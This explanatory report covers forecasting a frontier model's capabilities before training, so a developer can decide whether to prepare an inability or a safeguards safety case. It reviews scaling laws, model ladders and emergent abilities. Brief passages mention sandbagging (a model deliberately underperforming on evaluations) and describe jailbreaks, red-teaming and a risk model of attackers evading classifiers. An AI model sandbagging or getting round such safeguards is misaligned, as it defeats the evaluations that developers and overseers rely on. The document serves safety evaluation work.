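# Forecasting an AI model's capabilities before training to choose which safety argument to prepare

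## What would a forecast before training have to tell a developer?

Capability forecasting means predicting, before an AI model is trained, what it will be able to do. A company that trains one of the most advanced ("frontier") models needs to explain why the finished model is safe enough to release, and which explanation is valid depends on how capable the model is. If the model cannot help anybody break into a power grid's control systems, showing that is enough. If it can, the company has to show that protections around the model keep attackers from using the ability, which takes much longer. A developer that doesn't find out which case applies until the end of the training run may be months behind.

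### What a developer knows before a run

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer feeds text through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average error of those predictions, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Then, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that works through tasks with tools.

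Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and the computing alone costs around $500 million.

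By the time such a run starts, the developer has set the compute budget, assembled the data and chosen a recipe. It has usually trained smaller models in the same way and recorded their losses and scores. It does not yet know what the big model will be able to do. The recipe can still change, because developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, and recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that bigger and more varied datasets are associated with better overall performance, but researchers are unsure how particular features of the data produce particular abilities.

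Abilities are hard to measure because a low score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has yet found how to bring it out. The score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time or fine-tuning that evaluators use to get the model's best performance. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

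### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

The explanation a developer owes is called a safety case, a term from older industries. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following design rules was enough. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments that the developer has met them, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds.

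Their worked sketch is about an imagined model with a trillion parameters, pretrained with 10^26 operations and open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. The scope includes a margin for one year's improvement in prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan and use tools), so even a case about a finished model includes a small forecast. If progress exceeds the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

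That sketch uses an inability argument, in which the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even when it tries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. It breaks down the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims that tests can settle. The developer first writes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The template focuses on the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

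The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target computer system. One suite covers discovering vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well a non-expert and a "cybersecurity apprentice" would do with only internet search, since the claim is that a non-expert with the model still falls short of an apprentice. The developer then runs the tests with the model working alone, under some human oversight, or as an adviser to human participants.

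If all goes well, the model fails the tests, and the developer has to show that it failed because it lacks the capability. The evaluators may have done too little to draw the capability out. When the concern is the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the returns diminish. The model may also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, which they thought very unlikely in the models of 2024. They also concede that nobody can test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so they rely on monitoring after release for novel attacks.

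Once tests confirm that a model has the dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use an inability argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts at that point and makes a safeguards argument, which is that protections around the model prevent the harm it could cause. The paper's hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse, runs classifiers over every request and answer, checks identities, bans accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round the protections). A red team, people hired to play the attacker, then tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how much time the successes took.

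Those times go into a model of risk. Suppose an attacker who works for time $t$ with system $A$ succeeds with probability $p_A(t)$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers keep trying. With $a$ attempts a year, each doing damage $D$ if it succeeds, the expected yearly damage is

$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer compares this figure for the assistant with safeguards to the figure for a world without the assistant. In the calculation, safeguards delay attackers. An attacker who sends $Q$ requests a day completes $r$ of them in $r/Q$ days without safeguards, and in $r/Q + E(r)$ days if evading the safeguards takes another $E(r)$ days. If thirty days' work becomes ninety, and few attackers persist that long, the risk falls. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Because one new jailbreak can undo the delay, they want the red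 team to keep working as long as the model is available.

Terms vary a little between authors. Goemans and colleagues use "control" for an argument based on safeguards and "trustworthiness" for the argument that a model reliably won't do harm even though it could. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses much the same hierarchy of inability, control and alignment.

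### What the wrong preparation costs

The two arguments share some evidence, since the risk model above needs capability tests to estimate what an assistant without safeguards would add. But most of a safeguards case concerns things that a developer must build before anyone can test them. Anthropic tested one prototype set of classifiers in a two-month trial, in which 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attempting jailbreaks. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company decided to have stronger protections ready for its next most advanced model. It activated them with Claude Opus 4 that May, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The security measures alone included more than 100 controls by Anthropic's count, and the company was still improving the safeguards in February 2026.

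A developer that has prepared only an inability argument, and then finds that the model can do the harmful thing, faces months of delay or a release it cannot justify. Preparing safeguards that prove unnecessary is a less serious mistake, but classifiers add computing costs, block some legitimate users and take staff time from other work. The forecast must therefore come early enough for the developer to finish the slower of the two preparations before the argument is due. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes that developers time their protections by forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous level.

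### From compute to a safety argument

A developer that plans this way prepares several safety arguments, called branches, each for a model at a particular level of ability. The developer's policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger protections. To know before training which branch it will need, the developer has to infer loss from compute, a benchmark score from loss, a dangerous capability from the score, the threshold reached from the capability, and the branch from the threshold. These are different kinds of inference, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

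The step from compute to loss has the strongest evidence. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the pattern as holding across six orders of magnitude of model size. The pattern is empirical, though, and could fail at a scale nobody has tried.

A developer can forecast a model's loss correctly and still get its benchmark scores wrong, because loss averages over all the text the model predicts, while a benchmark measures one ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says that aggregate loss is predictable before training but that abrupt transitions break the same extrapolation for individual capabilities. Post-training can also raise a score that pretraining alone would have left low.

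A benchmark score can also misrepresent what a model can do. A model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may be unable to build a working application, and its training data may have included the test questions. Poor elicitation produces the opposite error, a low score from a model that can do the task.

Comparing a capability with a threshold can be hard even after training, though it should be the simpler task. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model crossed that threshold, and it noted that determining this takes longer as a model gets closer to the threshold. A forecast made before training is unlikely to be more precise than an assessment of the finished model.

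A developer who expects a model to cross a capability threshold also needs to know whether a safeguards argument would work for that model. The safeguards argument of Clymer and colleagues assumes that attackers need many requests over days or weeks, which gives the developer time to react. In their example simulation, three months pass between a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards and the point at which risk exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that a case of this kind is hard to justify where a handful of requests could do great harm. The argument also fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. A developer could therefore forecast the capability accurately and still have to postpone the release because no argument is ready.

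If each of the five steps were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 59% of the time. The task is easier than this figure suggests in one respect, because the developer only needs to know which side of a threshold the model will fall on and how confident to be, not the exact score. If the model is far below the threshold, even large errors at every step will not change which safety argument the developer should prepare, but a small error can change it if the model is close to the threshold.

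### Forecasts of a run, of the frontier and of a finished model

A forecast can be about a particular training run or about the frontier, meaning the best models anyone has. A forecast for a run predicts what its compute, data and recipe will produce. A frontier forecast predicts when the best models will reach some level, which requires a trend but no knowledge of any particular run. For example, the length of software task that AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months in the six years or so to 2025, and extending that trend gives a date for reaching a given length. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI expected forthcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk and stepped up its testing as a result. That prediction is closer to a frontier forecast than to a prediction for one run.

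Other forecasts predict how a finished model will behave once very many people use it, including behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests. These forecasts matter a great deal for safety, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after a system has been developed and deployed. But they require an existing model, so they cannot help a developer choose, before training, which safety argument to prepare. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of current safety cases, calls for attention to capabilities throughout a system's life, and these forecasts are part of that work.

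"Before training" sometimes means before a later stage of training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, from an existing model and the new data. In one test with the model Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning on harmless instructions that contained no safety topics raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method correctly predicted an increase, but its forecast of 52.10% implied a rise nearly three times as large as the actual one. Such a forecast may be useful, but it comes after someone has paid for pretraining, when a developer could already test the base model directly. Signals from a run in progress have the same limitation, although they can still prompt a developer to change course midway.

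### The proposal of 2023

Shortly before the safety cases described above, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that researchers might discover scaling laws that predict dangerous capabilities directly from features such as training data, algorithm and compute, without first predicting loss or benchmark scores. They also wanted developers to experiment with small versions of a model before training the large one. Depending on the results, a developer might decide against the run, evaluate the model more often during training, or start training only after meeting safety and security milestones. In an expert survey they cite, 94% of 51 respondents agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before training.

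Anderljung and colleagues presented this as a research hope. The related examples they could cite were of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task. Elsewhere in the same paper, they state that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. As a stopgap, they considered a compute limit, such as 10^26 operations. A regulator can check this limit before training begins, but it becomes less useful as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. They also considered exempting any model likely to perform worse than one already known to be safe, but recognized that a planned model may use less compute and still perform better because of a better algorithm or dataset.

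Their forecast also had a different main purpose, which was to help developers avoid dangerous models. Two years later, Anthropic used its expectations to prepare protections for a model it went on to release. Preparing a branch requires a less certain forecast than cancelling a run, because a developer can prepare for something that is merely likely. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that researchers could not reliably predict when specific capabilities would emerge.

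## How are benchmark scores predicted from smaller training runs?

To forecast a large model's benchmark score, a developer trains a model ladder, a series of small models trained with the same recipe on increasing amounts of compute, and extrapolates from their results. Most published methods do this in two steps, first predicting the large model's loss from its compute and then predicting its benchmark score from that loss. A more recent method predicts the score directly from compute.

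### The power law for loss

The usual formula for loss is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}.$$

Here $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The remainder, $A\,C^{-a}$, is the reducible loss. $A$ sets its size and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it shrinks. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-a}$.

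*Universal scaling law* (2026) gives Microsoft's scaling law for its model MAI-Base-2 as $L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428\,(C/10^{22})^{-0.177}$. The second term is the reducible loss, which is 0.428 at $10^{22}$ operations and falls by about a third with ten times as much compute. The values depend on the text used to measure the loss, so one company's numbers can't be compared with another's.

The formula goes back to 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues showed that pretraining loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues popularised a version with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ (the model's weights) and the number of training tokens $D$:

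$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{B}{N^{b}} + \frac{G}{D^{g}}.$$

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against the amount of data. At the best trade-off, both terms shrink at the same rate when the budget grows, and the formula reduces to the one above, with $a = bg/(b+g)$.

Kaplan and colleagues held that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues held that the two should grow together. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first view led to early language models being trained on too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to differences in method, such as which parameters each group counted and how carefully it tuned its small models.

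Predictions depend heavily on how well the small models are tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations, a rough one appeared with 64, and it became accurate only with 256. Large models are much less sensitive to these settings, so badly tuned small models can mislead a developer about a large run that would have gone well.

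The form of the equation can also introduce error. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the Hoffmann formula mispredicts loss when a model has very little or very much data for its size, because the formula treats the effects of size and data as independent. Adding one exponent that couples them cut the average percentage error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. This matters for commercial models, which developers often train on far more data than is optimal for the training compute, so that the finished model is small and cheap to run. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company's main runs typically use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, while most of its experiments on model design use 100 to 200, so a ladder built for those experiments would not be the right one for forecasting the main run.

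Even with the right formula, a forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that an error in the exponent widens the forecast's range with the logarithm of that distance, and uncertainty in $E$ widens it further. When Lourie and colleagues compared laws fitted to independent samples of runs, the laws agreed near the data but diverged further away. The forecast depends increasingly on $E$ at those distances, and $E$ varied greatly between samples.

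With a good ladder, though, loss forecasts can be very accurate. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, committed in advance to a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi ladder, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained with $10^{23}$ operations. The model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a smaller model in the ladder, reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. *Universal scaling law* extrapolated about 130-fold to MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and came within 0.3% of its final loss. The fit included three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the first 23% of the target run, so this was not quite a forecast before training.

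### From loss to a score

A safety team can't tell from a loss of 2.26 whether a model can find a software flaw. Loss alone is often enough for engineers, because they mostly want to know which of two training recipes is better. Microsoft AI compares recipes by estimating how much compute the old one would need to match the new one's loss. It measures that loss on nearly 40 collections of text, many of them private.

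The company avoids using accuracy at this stage because generating and grading full answers is expensive, and because accuracy depends on things that have little to do with ability. For example, a mathematics benchmark may require the final answer in a particular format. A small model may also have learned a fact but not how multiple-choice questions work, so its loss improves while its score stays at the level of random guessing.

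A team that needs the score has to add a second step. The common choice is an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(m-L)}},$$

where $m$ is the loss at which the model answers half the questions correctly and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. For multiple-choice tests, researchers raise the bottom of the curve to the guessing rate. $L$ may be the loss on general text, or the loss on the benchmark's own correct answers, which measures how much probability the model gives them.

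An invented example shows how the two steps combine. Suppose a developer has a ladder running from $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ operations. The fit gives $E = 1.7$ and a reducible loss of 1.0 at $10^{20}$, which shrinks by a factor of $10^{-0.05}$, about 11%, for each tenfold rise in compute. For a planned run of $10^{25}$ operations,

$$L = 1.7 + 1.0 \times 10^{-0.25} \approx 2.26.$$

With $k = 10$, the model should score 59% if the midpoint $m$ is 2.3 and 35% if it is 2.2. A developer that had decided to prepare a safeguards argument for any forecast above 50% would prepare it only in the first case.

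The ladder would give little help in choosing between the midpoints. Its largest model, at $10^{21}$ operations, has a loss of 2.59, for which the two curves predict scores of about 5% and 2%. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that is a difference of three correct answers. But the choice matters for the large model, which would need about 50 times as much training compute to reach 59% if the midpoint were 2.2.

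Errors in the step from compute to loss matter less in this example. Suppose the developer had wrongly set $E$ to 1.6 and adjusted the other two numbers so that the curve still matched the ladder at both ends. The two curves would differ by less than 0.001 in the middle, so nobody would notice the mistake. But the forecast loss for the large run would change by only 0.01, and the predicted score would rise from 59% to 62%.

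### How well the two steps have worked

The best-known early demonstration, in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), predicted benchmark performance without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested small models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the rate at which they solved them. OpenAI then extrapolated the law to GPT-4 from runs with a thousandth of the compute. The average followed a smooth curve, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

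Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores in two steps in 2024. It first predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy on multiple-choice tests. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute and was slightly too low.

Later that year, Bhagia and colleagues built a ladder for the open OLMo models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the error was 1.3% or less for both models. On four other tasks, where scores tended to be noisier, the average error was 6.9 percentage points. Using less compute for the ladder generally made the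 predictions worse.

These results all concern models released in 2024 or earlier. Outsiders have tried the method on newer ladders, whose checkpoints anyone can download, and their results are more mixed.

The two steps still predict well when the extrapolation is short. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) adapted the Llama 3 method, fitted it to runs of $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, and then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest run. The model's loss on correct answers and its score on a combined benchmark both matched the predicted curves.

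*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested a longer extrapolation within a single training run, that of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. It fitted accuracy against loss over the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the score after 1.4 million, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the curve matched the early checkpoints closely but overshot the final score by about 9 percentage points. A forecast using a measure computed from expert solutions to the same task was off by only 0.3 points. The paper attributes the difference to general loss not being specific to the task being forecast, so its relation to performance on any one task can drift during training.

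The Delphi ladder's overall loss forecast was very good, but its benchmark scores were harder to predict. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict its largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. The true score was about 26%. When they fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone, the forecast was essentially a flat line at zero, with an error of 16 to 24 percentage points. Every model used for the fit had scored near zero, so the data could not determine where the S-curve would rise.

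Marin's approach avoids this by fitting the S-curve to other developers' models, some of which already score well. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried this, with eleven outside models, and got a good S-curve. But when they held out enough of the larger Delphi models, their forecast of loss on GSM8K solutions was slightly off. The target model was near the steepest part of the curve, so the small error in loss became a large error in accuracy. A loss forecast that is accurate to 0.2% across all text may be less accurate for one kind of problem.

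van Adrichem and colleagues also point out that the approach requires reference models that are already better than the planned one. A company training beyond the public frontier has none. This makes the method least useful to the developers whose models are most likely to cross a new capability threshold.

### Going straight from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the two-step method is the wrong way to go about it, since errors in the predicted loss get larger when the S-curve converts them into accuracy. In December 2025 they proposed fitting the score to compute directly:

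$$-\log Q = \frac{K}{C^{\kappa}}.$$

$Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. $K$ and $\kappa$ are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. Each tenfold rise in compute shrinks $-\log Q$ by a constant factor, just as it shrinks the reducible loss in the earlier formula. If $\kappa$ were 0.1, a model scoring 20% would reach 28% with ten times the compute and 36% with a hundred times. The curve starts flat, steepens and then levels off towards 100%, so it has the S-shape researchers observe without a separate S-curve. Krajewski and colleagues include no equivalent of $E$ because they assume that unlimited compute would give a perfect score, but they offer a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain wrong or ambiguous answers.

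They tested the formula in 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and measured accuracy on twelve benchmarks. After fitting the formula to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, they predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

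In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fit the small runs better but predicted the large ones less accurately, much as happened with HellaSwag. A close fit to the ladder is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will hold. A developer learns more by leaving the largest ladder models out of the fit and testing how well it predicts their scores.

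Krajewski and colleagues also extended the formula to repeated attempts. The chance that a model solves a programming problem at least once in $k$ attempts rises with both $k$ and training compute. The extended formula predicted this chance on held-out data with an average error of 2.8 points. Repeated attempts are relevant to misuse because an attacker can usually try again.

I would not take the comparison as settling the matter in favour of the direct method.

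Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 6.7, far less than the thousandfold jump to GPT-4, and their fit left out every run that scored within 5 points of guessing. Almost all the models on the Delphi ladder are that weak on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a simple S-curve of score against compute to those models, which is also a direct method but uses a different formula. Their forecast was 12 points too low, even when the fit included models with up to a tenth of the target's compute. Better methods exist for scores near zero, but some tasks follow no such curve. Krajewski and colleagues also report average errors without calibrated ranges, while a developer choosing between safety arguments needs to know how likely the score is to exceed a given level.

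### Equal loss, similar ability

The two-step method assumes that a model's loss determines its benchmark score, however the model reached that loss. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence, meaning that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. They named the idea in October 2026, but most of the evidence comes from a year earlier.

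In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one ingredient of training at a time. For each kind of model, they plotted a smooth curve of the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Then they checked whether each change moved the models along the curve or onto a new one. Model size, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and optimiser settings had little or no effect on the curve. Even replacing the Llama design with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, barely moved it. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially, and just removing duplicate documents from one dataset moved it slightly.

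"Ability" in that study mostly means loss on correct answers, which can improve while accuracy stays at chance. On ARC-Challenge, one set of Mamba models followed the curve without doing better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues also ran a small check using accuracy, on tasks easy enough for their small models. Two variants of the transformer (the standard language-model design) followed the same trend. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found a common trend for average accuracy on five benchmarks, across model sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data. So some changes to the data don't seem to disrupt the trend, at least for an average over several tasks.

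Other changes break the link because loss is an average. Imagine a test text that is nine-tenths prose and one-tenth code. A model with a loss of 2.2 on both has an average of 2.2, and so does a model with 2.1 on prose and 3.1 on code, but the second is much worse at programming. Models trained on the same data seem to learn its parts in much the same proportions, so the average is a good guide to each part. New data changes the proportions. Krajewski and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4, a collection of web text. Scores on general questions still rose predictably with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

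A developer can therefore keep using its old curve from loss to score after changing a model's design, but has to measure the curve again after changing the data. Developers change their data often, sometimes within a single run. Microsoft AI trained the base model of MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, then on another 3.55 trillion in a phase that put more weight on science, mathematics and code. A developer would learn little about the finished model's programming ability from a ladder that left out the later phase, and a forecast of cyber capabilities would have to start from that ability.

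Post-training changes the data again, and none of the forecasts above deliberately includes it. Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and similar training can reshape the scores their formula predicts. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that loss on correct answers followed model size much less closely in families of post-trained models than in the Delphi ladder, and they judged the two-step method infeasible for those families. The most accurate forecasts so far are for base models, which few people will use.

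## How often do abilities appear that smaller models gave no sign of?

A model ladder can forecast an ability only if something about that ability is already changing across the small models. On many tests, scores stay at the level of guessing through several model sizes and then climb steeply, so a curve fitted to the flat part predicts no improvement. Researchers call this emergence. In the best-known count, about a third of tasks behaved this way. In a later count, about three-fifths of tasks were irregular in some way, including some on which larger models did worse. Both figures depend heavily on which tasks the researchers used and how they scored them.

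### A third of the tasks in BIG-bench

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, did far better. The next smaller model had used about half as much compute, so even a model close in scale gave little sign of the improvement. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at $10^{23}$ operations.

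The arithmetic test comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two of the researchers behind the paper sorted 210 of these tasks by hand according to how scores changed with scale.

| Pattern as models grew | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Near random, then jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Near random until Google's later PaLM models | 42 |
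| Near random for every model | 45 |
| Other (unrelated to scale, worse with scale, too few data) | 40 |

By this count, 67 tasks (32%) were emergent, including more than half of the 125 tasks on which larger models clearly did better. The two authors acknowledge that "near random" is a matter of judgement, though they agreed on every task they labelled emergent. No type of task stood out as prone to jumps, and arithmetic and mathematics had fewer than the two expected.

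In the same table, performance on 87 tasks looked flat before PaLM, which then did better than chance on 42 of them. A forecaster who took flat performance to mean lasting inability would have been wrong about nearly half the tasks. On 14 of the 42, the middle-sized PaLM model already beat chance with fewer parameters and slightly less training compute than the largest GPT-3, so more compute was not always the reason. Wei and colleagues suggest that changes to the design and better training data, with more code and more languages, may explain this. An ability can therefore appear at a level of compute where an older series of models showed no sign of it.

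### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is $n$ tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{exact-match score} \approx p^{\,n}.$$

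If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, a model that gets 50% of tokens right scores 0.1%, which will almost always show up as zero on a test of 100 questions. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Accuracy per token has improved steadily, but a chart of the test scores shows a long flat stretch and then a jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the small models turned out to be above chance. For some multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score,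 which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The paper also produced a jump on purpose, by giving an image classifier credit only when it labelled several images in a row correctly.

Schaeffer and colleagues' most quoted figure is that more than 92% of the hand-labelled jumps in BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. This does not mean that 92% of the jumps vanished under another rule, which they could check only where they had the models' outputs. They could not check PaLM, which was private and accounts for 42 of the 67 emergent tasks above. They say explicitly that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities.

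### Jumps that remain

Even if the reply is right about a particular test, it may not help a developer whose threshold is all-or-nothing. For example, an attacker who completes nine of an exploit's ten steps has not broken in. The developer can extrapolate the smoother measure and then convert it back into a success rate, but the conversion magnifies errors. A forecast of 95% success per step implies 60% success over ten independent steps, but the true figure is 48% if the per-step rate is 93%, and 74% if it is 97%. Real steps are not independent either, and the reply includes the same caveat about tokens.

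Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. On three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues had found a jump even in scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer and his co-authors answer that some of those scores are very sensitive to small changes in the error rate. Wei and colleagues had also found that on six emergent tasks, loss on the correct answers improved in small models while accuracy stayed near random. So there was a sign, but it did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would jump.

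The Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but it did not smooth out those reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The paper tracks saved copies of models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the correct answer all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

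Small models are also structurally unable to do some tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the metric would not enable a model with too few layers to do the task, but the task is artificial, so we can learn little from it about how common such limits are.

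### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that whether a model gets a question right depends on the probability it gives to the wrong answers as well as to the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem using five families of models and twelve benchmarks.

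Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A scaling law that predicted the 0.4 perfectly could not predict which of these would happen.

On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer had a correlation with training compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total given to all the listed options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The Brier score did not restore them, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers.

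These fluctuations don't cancel out in any simple way over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows, a pattern that such a method could use. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody had yet shown that the trends could be extrapolated.

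### The 39% result

These explanations concern particular scoring rules. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often the curves are regular at all. They trained no models for this. They reused results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024, covering 46 tasks and models trained on several collections of text. Gadre and colleagues had proposed that a task score $y$ follows the loss $L$ on held-out text according to

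$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b,$$

which is a straight line if one plots the score against $e^{cL}$ instead of $L$. The test was whether each task's results lay close to such a line. Eighteen did, or 39%.

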